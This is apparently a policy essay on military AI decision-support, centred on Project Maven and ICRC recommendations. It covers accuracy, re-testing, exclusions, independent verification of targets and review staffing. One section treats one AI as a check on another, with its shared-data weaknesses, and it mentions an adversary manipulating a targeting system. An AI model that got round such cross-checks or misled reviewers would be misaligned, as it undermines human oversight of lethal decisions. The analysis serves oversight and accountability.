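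*Point, click, destroy* describes similar cases from Manson's book. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The Maven team started with more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept about two dozen for use there.

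"Accuracy" can also measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm, sent to the Middle East in December 2017, reached about 80 per cent accuracy within a week. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early deployment in Somalia. The places differed, but both figures could be true of the same software. Software that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also raises 100 false alerts has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its alerts are wrong. A force needs to know both the share of targets found and the share of alerts that are wrong, for its own terrain. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, or 4,000 over an area 20 kilometres by 20.

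More recent public figures mostly measure speed. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023–24 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It adds that, by all accounts, the system has improved dramatically since. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster again. Neither figure measures how often staff identified the targets correctly.

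The amount of error a force can accept also depends on location. Manson told Bateman that US planners expect to tolerate more error at sea than on land. A detector that cannot tell one warship from another may be good enough if they have declared a stretch of water a war zone and civilian ships have had time to leave, but it would be unacceptable over a city.

### A permitted use, and how a system drifts outside it

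A permission can be short. Here is an invented one for the brigade's launcher detector.

| | What the brigade permits | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flagging possible wheeled rocket launchers for an analyst to look at | Any use to rate people, rank targets or recommend strikes |
| Place and time | Open farmland in one province, by day, May to September | A move into a town, night work, snow |
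| Sensor | One type of drone camera, below 3,000 metres | A new camera, or satellite images |
| Software | The version that passed the tests | A new model, a new alert threshold, or a new program that receives the alerts |
| Performance | 92 of 100 launchers found, three false alerts per hour of video, with decoys present | Clearly worse results in the field |

Now suppose that the front moves in October and the drones start to film a town with fire engines and market lorries. The supplier sends an update meant to reduce false alerts. A staff officer short of analysts connects the detector to the target list, so that every high-scoring alert receives coordinates and a priority. Analysts notice that alerts cluster around certain houses and begin to treat the residents as fighters. The screen looks much as it did in June, but by November the brigade is using a farmland vehicle detector in a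 built-up area to nominate targets and judge who is hostile, without anyone having decided that it should.

Each of those changes goes outside the limits in the table, so anyone who checked it would have stopped to ask, but people under pressure may not check. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* quotes an international lawyer who wants "hard-wired limits on where and when systems may operate". The detector could stop issuing alerts outside a boundary on the map or after a certain date. A hard limit may also switch the software off when a unit most needs it. A reasonable compromise is to let a named commander lift the limit for a stated period and record the reason.

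Maven's own growth follows the same path on a much larger scale. In 2017 its purpose was to find objects in drone video, and Pentagon officials described it as an intelligence tool, far removed from targeting. The 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. It has since detected migrants at the US border and drug boats in the Caribbean, and CSIS's figures imply about 80,000 users. Manson's book contends that faster targeting was the aim from the beginning, in which case the expansion was largely deliberate. A written permission would not have stopped officials who wanted the wider uses, but it would have required them to approve and test each one.

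### Testing again after a change

The ICRC wants developers to re-test an AI-DSS whenever its intended use changes, a modification alters its function or effects, or it performs worse than expected in the field. The first two cases also call for an updated legal review. Users should receive a record of what the tests did not cover, such as use outside simulation. A force that has suspended a faulty system should have it tested and reviewed again before using it.

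Conditions change often in war. Once a force starts moving launchers inside ordinary lorries, a detector trained on earlier footage becomes less accurate, even though nobody has altered it.

Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it is also a modification. Manson told Bateman that in the early days of the invasion of Ukraine, US staff got companies to retrain Maven's algorithms overnight on new imagery, including pictures of the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Developers can't repeat months of trials in a night, but they can keep a library of footage with known answers and run every new version against it before release, which takes hours. The library should include old conditions as well as new ones, since a model that has improved on snow may have become worse on mud. The library will always lag behind the enemy's latest trick, so a version released this way should have a narrower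 permission until fuller tests are complete.

### Language models without a single task

These limits assume that a system has a defined task. Maven's image detectors do, because developers trained them to recognise particular things. But Maven also contains large language models, trained on websites, books and code, that can summarise a report, answer a question about troop movements or propose a plan. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents describe tools for analysing uploaded files, for interactive assistants, and for building new functions around a language model without writing code. With tools like these, an officer can quickly create a task that no tester has considered.

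Public accounts disagree about what the language model in Maven does. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps to synchronise Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise the first day's targets in the Iran campaign. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action, which would be prediction and prescription. If each use had a written permission, the Pentagon's own officers would at least know which account was right.

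Reliability differs so much between tasks that one test score for a whole model means little. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and invented details about things that do not exist up to 94 per cent of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, so current rates may be quite different, but the width of the range is a more lasting reason for caution.

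One workable approach is to approve specific functions instead of whole models. *Stop Saying "AI"* argues that rules should address particular systems and their applications, and it treats intelligence processing separately from target nomination. In Maven, for example, a force could permit a function that searches the no-strike list around a set of coordinates and returns the matching records. Testers can count the records this function misses, but they could not score an open text box in which an officer asks what the enemy will do next, so the force would keep the text box out of targeting. The military would lose some of the flexibility for which it bought a language model.

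Each function would need testing again when the model underneath it changes. Palantir says its software can work with many different models, but this compatibility does not show that a new model will give the same answers as the old one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies' models. A no-strike search that worked well with Claude might miss a clinic because the successor phrases its queries differently, and only testing would reveal the problem.

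Current US policy works against restricting AI to tested uses. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release, and a new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists assurance, meaning work to make AI reliable and controllable, among its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it assigns no office or money to that work. Toh and Ayoub (2026) add in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems. They also doubt that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to check proprietary products.

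Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers to speed were overdue for removal and that the advantage goes to the military that uses AI most widely. But they argue that hasty evaluation works against wide use, because operators bypass systems they have learned not to trust. Maven's early use in Somalia partly supports this. Special operators there found the first version useless and disconnected it, but they came to value it after working with a contractor on site, which suggests that some faults appear only in the field. A limited trial under supervision would allow that kind of learning without letting a strike depend on the software.

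### The outright exclusions

The ICRC says that AI-DSS "must never be incorporated into nuclear-weapon command-and-control systems". The testing rule is a good argument for this ban, because no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. Developers therefore have no real cases to train or test on, and a simulation can only include what its designers thought of. A mistake could also kill millions before anyone could review and suspend the system.

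The exclusion is broad, however, because nuclear command and control may include the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders, as well as the decision to launch. A classifier might make nuclear war less likely by helping officers recognise a false alarm, but it can also produce a false alarm or dismiss a true one, and officers with minutes to decide could hardly check it. The case for excluding AI from recommending a launch is much stronger than the case for excluding it from tasks such as scheduling radar maintenance.

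The ICRC would also forbid using an AI-DSS to generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons which attack people autonomously. For example, software could score the residents of a city and send the faces of the highest-scoring ones to a drone, which then searches for them and attacks. No person would make a judgement about the individual killed, either in the scoring or in the strike. The ICRC separately wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and this exclusion would prevent an AI-DSS from supplying them with targeting information.

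The scope of the exclusion depends largely on the word "directly". If an officer approves a list of 500 faces before the drone takes off, a lawyer might argue that the feed is no longer direct. But the officer would not know where each person would be when attacked, who would be nearby, or whether the person would be trying to surrender. The exclusion would be easier to apply if it covered any list of people that goes to such a weapon, even if an officer had approved it.

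Software for finding ships or vehicles falls outside this exclusion. *Point, click, destroy* reports that algorithms developed by Maven are now built into weapons, and describes an explosive drone and a jet ski loaded with explosives that could find and attack targets on their own. Manson told Bateman that developers had taken algorithms meant for finding things such as tanks in satellite images and tried to make them recognise Chinese warships from a drone, with mixed results. The ICRC wants strict limits on weapons of this type but not a complete ban.

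Systems that keep learning while in use are a less settled case. Zhou and Greipl suggest that constraints on them may be necessary because they are particularly unpredictable. Such a system adjusts to new data, so after a week it is no longer the version that passed the test. It could also learn from its users' mistakes. One officer described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If a system treated each acceptance as a correct answer, any error the officer accepted would become more likely to recur. Developers can avoid this by freezing the software during operations, collecting the new data separately, and releasing an updated version after tests. The frozen software will become outdated, but testers can measure how quickly.

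### Objections to fixed bans

Some officers think enemies will force them to abandon such limits. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would leave the United States no choice. This argument has some force for battlefield software but little for nuclear command, because an opponent gains nothing worth copying by handing launch decisions to unreliable software. There is real disagreement over autonomous weapons that target people. A state facing swarms of them might want its own, and the treaty the ICRC proposes to bind every side does not yet exist.

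Bans can also lead to deaths. During preparations for a US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than one second. A rule against using the software in strike operations would have denied the crew that warning. This is a good argument against banning AI from targeting altogether, though the ICRC does not propose such a ban. Detecting people near a target is a defined task that testers can measure, so it could qualify for permission quite easily.

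Human analysts did better than Maven in the figures from 2024. A former member of the Maven team, with a case of friendly fire in mind, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The figures contradict that as a general claim, but it may well be true today for a particular task. A force can find out by comparing a staff that has the system with one that does not, under the conditions in which the force will use it. If the staff with the system clearly makes fewer mistakes, the force needs to justify keeping the system out.

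Nathan Wood and his co-authors object in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a system by itself rarely shows whether its use is permissible, because that depends heavily on the context and the limits placed on it. A fixed ban that names a technology will therefore prohibit harmless uses and miss dangerous ones that go by another name. Most of the ICRC's limits avoid this problem because they refer to uses. The objection applies more strongly to the nuclear exclusion, which covers a whole system of command regardless of what the software does there. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that rival states can agree more easily on a simple line than on a list of approved functions, and that getting a function wrong would be catastrophic.

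### What the restrictions cost in speed

Once a system is approved, restricting it to tested tasks and conditions adds almost nothing to the time a force spends on each target, provided the force stays within those conditions. The brigade's detector flags a launcher on farmland in June as quickly as an untested detector would. Most of the delay comes earlier, while developers collect data, run trials and wait for legal review.

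Changing conditions add more delay. When the drones reach the town, the brigade has to go back to watching the video by eye until the detector has passed new tests. That may take days, and launchers that the software might have detected will escape in the meantime. Part of this delay would occur without any rule, because software that doesn't work in new conditions has to be adapted before it is useful. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but according to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps wasn't frequently passing on locations found with Maven's help until May, after it had solved some early technical problems.

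A force can do much of this work in peacetime. It can film the towns and forests where it might have to fight, including in winter, label the images, and test its models on them. This is expensive, and planners will guess wrong about some of the places, but it reduces delays during a war.

General-purpose models are harder to plan for because new ones appear so often. If a full set of tests takes three months and suppliers release a better model every two months, a force that tests properly will always be at least one model behind. It can accept a few mistakes from a newer, untested model when summarising supply reports, but for anything that influences whom it attacks, an older model with known faults is safer unless the new one corrects an error that is already getting people killed.

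## Checking AI outputs against independent sources

Testing can establish how often an AI-DSS makes mistakes, but finding out which individual outputs are wrong requires comparing them with other information. In the thirteenth of its sixteen recommendations, the ICRC says that users must not rely on an AI output as the sole basis for a legal assessment and need to check it against "all other reasonably available intelligence", whether they are choosing a target or deciding whom to detain.

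The ICRC supports checking AI outputs against other sources because these may show that an output is incomplete, inaccurate or lacks context. Stewart and Hinds add that staff should cross-check any source in war, but that AI outputs need it more because it can be extremely difficult to verify them from the way the system works. An analyst can ask a scout how far away he stood and whether it was dark, but has much less to question in a classifier's score of 0.94. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that states may come to treat such probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment.

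The recommendation is to use all available sources, but it does not include the word "independent". A staff could follow it by consulting five databases and still miss an error that four of them had copied from the fifth. The recommendation achieves its purpose only if at least one source is independent, meaning that its errors do not come from the same data or reasoning as the output.

Intelligence services have long made this distinction. The Admiralty Code, in wide use since the 1940s, grades the source and the information separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, studied how analysts judge reports rated with the code. According to a Wikipedia article, *Intelligence source and information reliability*, information gets the top grade for credibility only if independent sources confirm it. An unconfirmed report that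 is logical and fits the other information is only "probably true". By that standard, an AI output that no independent source has confirmed could not get the top grade, however high its score.

### Checking the warehouse

The software flagged the warehouse after lorries had stopped there on four nights. An analyst should first trace the evidence for that nomination. Suppose the file cites drone video, a database entry that lists the building as a munitions store, and a language model's summary of the case. A colleague created the database entry last week after seeing the software's first alert, and the summary draws on the video and that entry. The three apparent sources therefore all go back to one classifier and the lorries' night-time stops.

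The ICRC wants interfaces to support this tracing by showing users how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight each dataset carries and how current it is. Without such a display, analysts may be unable to trace an output to its sources. Stewart and Hinds think that finding the origin of an error becomes almost impossible once several layers of analysis build on each other. An analyst who cannot establish where the parts of a file came from should treat the whole file as one source.

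The next step is to choose a source with a different origin, because more night video from the same drone would probably repeat the mistake. The source must also be able to reveal that mistake. A radar satellite is independent of the drone, but its image would show the same roof whether rockets or families were underneath. A daytime photograph of the yard would be more useful, and a report from someone who had been inside would be better still.

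The analyst then looks for evidence that the building is civilian. This takes deliberate effort, partly because of automation bias. Lorries arriving on a fifth night would fit a food delivery as well as a rocket store. If families were sheltering there, the analyst would expect to see washing lines, water tankers and children in the yard by day. Knowledge of local life can be more useful than another picture. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of software for finding temporary command centres that misclassifies a peaceful gathering as enemy activity because its training data did not reflect local religious or cultural practices. Someone who knew that the gathering fell on the date of a festival could correct the error.

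If the daytime photograph shows washing lines, the analyst should record what it shows, when it was taken and which claim it contradicts, in the part of the file that the commander will read. If software instead used the photograph only to lower the overall score from 94 to 81, the commander would see a slightly weaker case for a strike without knowing that families might be present.

The force also needs to decide in advance what to do when an independent source contradicts the AI output. It can put the target on hold until someone answers a specific question, such as who sleeps in the building. It can send the file to an officer who sees both pieces of evidence and has the authority to cancel the strike. Or it can drop the target, but it must then also correct the database, or the software may nominate the same warehouse again. Any analyst should be able to trigger a hold. Cautious staff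 could stall a campaign this way, so a hold might expire after a day or two, but the file should then go to a senior officer, not back into the queue for attack.

Authorities can check an AI output about a detainee by talking to the person, which they cannot do with the target of an air strike. Software might flag a man because his phone was often near the phones of fighters. He may explain that he drives a taxi, and the authorities can ask his employer whether that is true. The ICRC wants detaining authorities to keep direct contact with detainees, partly because they lose important insights without it. A mistaken detention does harm, but the authorities can still release the person.

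### What a shared database does to a second check

The more independent a second source is of the software it checks, the more mistakes it can catch. In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 sites, of which 900 are valid targets and 100 are mistakes. A second source catches 80 per cent of the mistakes it is able to detect and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the valid targets. If it is fully independent, it is able to detect all 100 mistakes, so it catches 80 and misses 20.

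If 75 of the 100 mistakes come from old entries in a database that the second source also uses, the second source will repeat all 75. Checking against it will catch 80 per cent of the other 25, which is 20, so 80 mistakes will remain undetected.

| | Independent second source | Second source with the same database |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 80 | 20 |
| Mistakes left | 20 | 80 |
| Valid targets wrongly rejected | 45 | 45 |
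| Sites that pass the check | 875 | 935 |
| Mistakes among sites that pass | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Before the check, 10 per cent of the sites were mistakes. Checking them against the source that shares the database lowers this figure only to 8.6 per cent, yet a staff officer could truthfully tell the commander that two sources agreed on every site.

The shared database also makes the check look worse than it is to the staff who run it. The independent source rejects 125 sites, 80 of them correctly (64 per cent). The source that shares the database rejects 65, 20 of them correctly (31 per cent). Staff who followed up these 65 rejections would find that more than two in three were false alarms, and might reasonably stop following them up.

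Adding more sources of the same kind barely helps, because the 75 mistakes from the database remain however many the force consults. One independent source with the same 80 per cent detection rate would cut the 80 remaining mistakes to 16.

Real sources are seldom fully independent or fully dependent. Even two sources with nothing in common may make the same mistake when the case is hard, such as a clinic with no sign on its roof. The first column is therefore close to a best case. A force can estimate how much its own sources overlap by tracing a sample of past mistakes to their origins.

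### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States made this kind of mistake long before it used AI for targeting. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* and denied that anyone had knowingly targeted the embassy.

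The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that procured supplies for the military. The CIA had its street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated them with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position, and mistook the embassy, about 300 metres away, for the headquarters.

The checks that should have caught the mistake then failed. Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and schools near the coordinates, but every database that listed the embassy gave its old address, some four miles away, although it had moved in 1996. Satellite images showed no flags or seals. At three CIA meetings to review the nomination, nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The file contained no warning that the location was uncertain, so military reviewers assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates on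 the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, which Tenet called "a circular process".

The satellite images did not depend on the faulty databases, but they could not show that the building was an embassy, because it looked like an office block from above. However, US officials had visited the embassy at its new address, some intelligence employees knew where it was, and a 1997 report mentioned the address. The *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* concluded that the review had consulted no person or document that could have corrected the mistake.

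One officer doubted that the chosen building was the headquarters, which he remembered as being a block away. He had learned of the nomination by chance. Three days before the strike he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his doubts. He then left for a training course without managing to pass it on. When he returned on 7 May and called Naples again, the aircraft was already on its way. Recollections differ about what he said, but his concern never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack. An objection is easily lost when it depends on one person reaching another by telephone, so a hold should attach to the file itself.

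John Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defence, said this was the only case he knew of in the campaign in which the force had a legitimate target but located it in the wrong building. US and allied aircraft struck many hundreds of targets over 78 days, so the checks may have worked well overall. But the mistaken bombing of an embassy comes to light within hours, and Washington might never have heard about the error if the building had been a private warehouse.

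### Circular reporting and fused data

Circular reporting happens when one claim comes back by several routes and looks like several claims. In the warehouse file, a database entry appeared to confirm the alert it came from. People have always made this mistake, but software can make it faster and on a larger scale. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), an article on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, warns that an AI-DSS can rapidly absorb outdated data and spread the error through the targeting process unless someone verifies the data independently. Its example is the strike on a school in Minab, which reportedly began with an outdated database entry.

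Circular reporting inflates confidence by making one report look like several. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a building is a rocket store, and an analyst receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the building is a rocket store as if it is not. The odds that it is one become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Three independent reports of the same quality would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98 per cent. But if the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability is still 80 per cent, and software that treats them as independent will wrongly display 98 per cent.

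Data fusion, the merging of many feeds into one picture, can make this problem better or worse. A platform that shows yesterday's photograph beside a database entry from 2015 helps an analyst notice that the building has changed. If the platform instead reduces everything it holds on the building to one red icon and one score, the analyst cannot tell that it all came from the old entry. The effect depends on whether each item keeps a record of its origin and date. With such records, software could group the reports by origin and show "four reports, one origin" instead of four confirmations.

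Records of origin won't always show whether two reports are independent. Intelligence services disguise their sources to protect them, so two allies may pass on reports from the same informant without either being able to tell. The records also have to survive copying between systems, and staff who retype coordinates into a new form will lose them.

### Using one AI to check another

A second AI is an attractive check because it can go through 1,000 files without tiring. Whether it is independent depends mainly on what data it uses. If two image classifiers examine the same night video, a good decoy may fool both. Stewart and Hinds describe how an adversary might manipulate a targeting system into identifying school buses as enemy vehicles. A model from a different company might resist that attack, but if both companies trained on the same mislabelled pictures, their models will share those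 errors.

A language model that reviews another system's recommendation has a similar weakness. It can detect that two dates in the file conflict or that the coordinates lie in a river, but it cannot detect that the database is out of date if it has no other source. If it receives the first system's conclusion along with the evidence, its answer may also be biased towards that conclusion. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the second model only the raw evidence and comparing the two answers afterwards.

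Developers can also measure independence directly by running both systems on footage with known answers and counting how often both fail on the same item. If each misidentifies 10 per cent of the buildings and their failures are unrelated, both should fail on about 1 per cent. If both fail on 7 per cent, the second system would miss most of the first system's errors. This is a better test than asking whether the products come from different suppliers, but the result applies only to the conditions in the footage.

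AI is most useful as a check when it brings in different data. For example, a program might compare last year's photograph of a site with yesterday's, or search the web for a school or clinic at the address. The software finds this information quickly, but the new photograph or the website is what makes the check independent.

A sensible rule would put a target on hold if a second AI flagged a problem with its file, but would not treat a matching output as confirmation unless it was based on separate evidence. This rule would cause some false alarms, and an officer would have to resolve each one.

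### Which sources a force can realistically use

Fresh imagery is usually the easiest independent source to obtain. It can show a change of use that is visible from outside, such as a new wall or a playground. Cloud can block it, and it shows little about what happens indoors.

Human reporting can fill that gap. An informant may know that families moved into the warehouse last month, but may also lie, repeat a rumour or want revenge on the owner. In many places there is nobody to ask. Yet the Belgrade case suggests that useful witnesses may work for the force itself, so it can check a target's location with little effort by circulating it among staff who have served in the city. Other governments can also help. After the embassy bombing, Tenet said the United States would ask them to help locate their facilities in future conflicts.

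The ICRC recommends using open-source repositories to learn where civilians are in urban warfare, and thinks AI tools can probably help collect and combine this material. A school's website or a parent's photographs can provide information that satellite images cannot. But mapmakers copy from each other, and public maps go out of date. In 1999 the officer looking for the Yugoslav headquarters used two commercial maps and a US government map. None of them showed the Chinese embassy correctly, and neither did some later Yugoslav government maps.

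No-strike lists, which record protected sites such as hospitals, take only seconds to search. A match is strong evidence against an attack, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence that a site is unprotected, because armed forces put more effort into recording things they may want to hit. Tenet told Congress that the databases were built "to catalog targets not non-targets". For this check to work, a force has to spend money in peacetime on recording places it never intends to attack, and keep updating the list during a war as schools become shelters.

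### What counts as "reasonably available"

The recommendation does not define "reasonably available". The closest legal standard is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. An article on Völkerrechtsblog explains that, under this duty, a commander who relies on intelligence from elsewhere must still assess how reliable it is. The article also cites the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose final report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign states that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. A force therefore cannot excuse a poor check by saying it had no such system.

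The duty to verify is harder to apply when equipment is scarce. Stewart and Hinds read it as a requirement to make the most of the available surveillance assets. But a drone that is protecting a convoy may not be reasonably available to photograph a warehouse, even though the commander could order it there. A commander who doesn't redirect the drone should at least have a reason of that kind. Wanting to use it to find more targets is a weaker reason when the strike on the warehouse can wait.

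AI is likely to widen the range of information that a court or an investigator considers available. A post on the ICRC's blog (2026) discusses an attack on a power grid. Planners used to assess the effect on hospitals and water pumps in general terms, which left them wide latitude over what they could reasonably have foreseen. Software can now simulate the outage and its effects on services that depend on the supply, so it is harder to argue that nobody could have anticipated the harm. It is similarly hard to argue that information was unavailable when a two-second web search would have found it.

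*Völkerrechtsblog* infers that checking the Minab school was feasible because journalists identified it from open sources. One can fairly object that this relies on hindsight, since the journalists already knew which building to look up, while a staff with 1,000 sites does not know which one is wrong. The objection is strongest when people search by hand under attack, and much weaker when software can run the same search on every site and the attacker has chosen the date.

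### The cost in time

Collecting new information takes time. A drone may need an hour to reach a site, a satellite may not pass until tomorrow, and an informant may take days to answer. The delay rarely matters much for a fixed site, but it matters more if the force has many sites to check and few sensors. With 20 drones and two hours per site, including the flight, photographing 1,000 sites would take 100 hours, or a little over four days. A force could shorten the wait by starting with buildings in towns and with files that have a single origin or an old database entry.

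If a launcher will drive off in ten minutes, the staff can check the target using only sensors already overhead and information already on file. But they can do part of the check beforehand by mapping the shelters, schools and clinics in an area where they expect launchers to appear.

Another drawback of the check is that the second source wrongly rejected 45 valid targets. If they are barracks, a fresh look will restore most of them to the list within days. If they are launchers, they will be gone by then, and some may fire again at soldiers or at a town. A force might therefore accept weaker confirmation for a launcher that has just fired than for a parked lorry that resembles one.

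Automated comparison adds very little delay, since software can compare all 1,000 sites with a no-strike list and several maps in minutes. But analysts still need time to examine each disagreement, and the comparison may use the same database as the nomination. In the worked example, the 80 remaining mistakes are all among the 935 sites on which the two sources agree, so a force that sends its drones only to the disputed sites will miss them all. It should also photograph a random sample of the agreed sites. A sample of 100 would contain eight or nine mistakes on average, enough to show the staff that their two sources share a fault before they attack the rest.

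## Keeping time for deliberation

A second source helps only if someone has time to consider what it shows. Armed forces faced this problem long before AI, and the ICRC's recommendation on time builds on one of their practices.

### Tactical patience before AI

The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-07.6* (2015), a manual on protecting civilians, describes a situation that calls for tactical patience, the practice of slowing down before using force. Soldiers see people digging at night. The diggers may be burying a bomb or may be farmers avoiding the daytime heat. If the soldiers can keep watching from a safe distance, they will probably find out which.

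The manual suggests questions for deciding whether to wait, such as how important the objective is, how great the threat to the unit is, and whether the situation is likely to become clearer with time. Waiting does little harm if nobody is due to use the road that night, but it could lead to deaths if a convoy will reach the spot in three minutes. The Army accepts that some situations require an instant decision and that soldiers often can't work through a list of questions under pressure, so it advises units to consider the questions while preparing for an operation. Commanders may also put off an attack on a lawful target if it is too likely to harm civilians, and senior commanders may reserve the riskiest decisions for themselves.

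Waiting can also change the situation. Stewart and Hinds point out that it gives a force time to issue warnings, and gives civilians time to take shelter, stock up on food and water, or leave. They cite military planning doctrine under which a staff has little excuse for hasty planning when time is available and speed brings no advantage.

In Afghanistan, leaders of the NATO-led force asked for more of this kind of care, which became known as "courageous restraint", but units found it hard to apply. The US Army then turned its attention to war with major powers. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) warned that the Army's new field manual dealt almost entirely with such wars. It argued that officers can come to see tactical patience as a serious vulnerability when speed may decide the first engagement.

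### What recommendation 15 asks for

In the fifteenth of its sixteen recommendations, one of the mildest, the ICRC says that armed forces "should consider" how to maintain practices such as tactical patience when they use an AI-DSS, and that this "may involve purposely slowing down at certain points". It doesn't specify which points, or for how long. A staff could comply by considering the matter and changing nothing. The vagueness has a good reason, since a delay that suits an attack on a barracks would make air defence impossible, but it leaves each force to write its own rules.

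Forces need such rules now because software can remove the unplanned pauses that slow work used to create. While officers spent an afternoon matching bombs and aircraft to targets, a late report could come in or an analyst could have second thoughts. An Israeli tool called Fire Factory reportedly cuts the time needed to assemble an attack from hours to minutes. A force that uses such software has to deliberately restore some of the lost time.

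The simplest rule is a minimum review time. For example, the software could keep the approval button inactive until the reviewer has had the file open for 30 minutes. This takes half an hour of the reviewer's day and delays approval of the target by the same amount.

A pause before approval delays the decision on a target but takes up little staff time. Suppose a reviewer finishes the file on a warehouse in the evening, and nobody may approve the strike until someone has checked for new information the next morning. The reviewer can work on other files in the meantime. The morning check is essential, because without it the pause only makes the information older.

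A cap limits how many nominations each reviewer receives. A cap of 16 in an eight-hour shift allows an average of half an hour per nomination, but the reviewer can spend five minutes on a gun in an open field and two hours on a block of flats. This flexibility usually makes a cap more sensible than a uniform minimum review time, although a reviewer who wants to finish early can still rush.

A force can also require a longer review where civilians are likely to be present. But staff may learn about civilians from the same file they are supposed to question. At the warehouse, the casualty estimate showed almost nobody inside at night because it was based on the assumption that the building was a rocket store. A rule using that estimate would have given the warehouse a short review. The force should use a cruder trigger that the software's mistake cannot affect, such as whether the building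 stands within 500 metres of housing.

Some of the most useful deliberation is about the rules a system applies rather than individual targets. If software lists everyone who scores above a threshold, the choice of threshold affects thousands of people. Spending a week on that choice delays the first list by a week but does not add to the time spent on each later target.

### How many reviewers a force needs

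A simple formula gives the staff that a review time requires:

reviewers needed = (nominations per hour × hours per review) ÷ share of time spent reviewing

Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about as many as Claude reportedly suggested on the first day of the Iran campaign. If each review takes 20 seconds, one person could approve the whole list in 5.6 hours, within a single shift. If each takes 30 minutes, the list requires 500 hours of review. To finish that in 24 hours, the force needs about 21 people reviewing at all times, or about 26 on duty if each spends 80 per cent of the time on reviews and the rest on breaks, briefings and handovers.

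| Time per review | Total work for 1,000 nominations | Reviewers on duty, all reviewing constantly | Reviewers on duty, each reviewing 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 26 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 83 | 104 |

The last two columns show the number of people on duty at any moment. To keep 26 reviewers on duty in eight-hour shifts, a force needs about 78 people, plus cover for illness and leave.

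The 78 reviewers would far outnumber the staff of about 20 who used Maven in the exercises of 2023–24. Those 20 could not give 1,000 nominations half an hour each even if they did nothing else. But adding the reviewers would bring the staff to about 100, while the targeting cell whose performance the 20 matched had more than 2,000. On these figures, a force could give each target half an hour of human review and still need about 95 per cent fewer staff. The comparison is rough, since the exercises may have involved fewer targets a day, and it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding experienced analysts. Still, it suggests that the software saves enough staff time to allow a good deal of deliberation.

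If a force instead fixes the number of reviewers, it can use the formula to calculate the review time per target. Ten reviewers on duty at all times, each reviewing for 80 per cent of the time, can spend about 11.5 minutes on each of 1,000 daily nominations. If a software update doubles the nominations, that falls to less than six minutes, even though nobody has ordered faster reviews.

With a 30-minute minimum, the same ten reviewers would review 384 files in a day and leave 616 waiting. A commander would then have to find more reviewers or choose which nominations to drop. Without the minimum, reviewers make up for the shortage by reading faster, and the commander may never learn of it.

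The formula also works only if nominations arrive at an even rate. If 300 arrive within an hour of a satellite pass, 26 reviewers who together complete about 42 an hour will need about seven hours to review them all. The force can review the most urgent first, but the last ones will be out of date by the time anyone opens them.

### Delay that extra staff cannot remove

With 26 reviewers on duty, the force can process 1,000 targets a day as it did before. But each target still spends half an hour in review, and adding more reviewers would not remove that delay. Two analysts can split a file, with one looking at images while the other searches records, but whoever judges the case has to take in what both have found.

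This half-hour delay hardly matters in deliberate targeting, because it is about 2 per cent of a 24-hour planning period and other staff can choose the weapon in the meantime.

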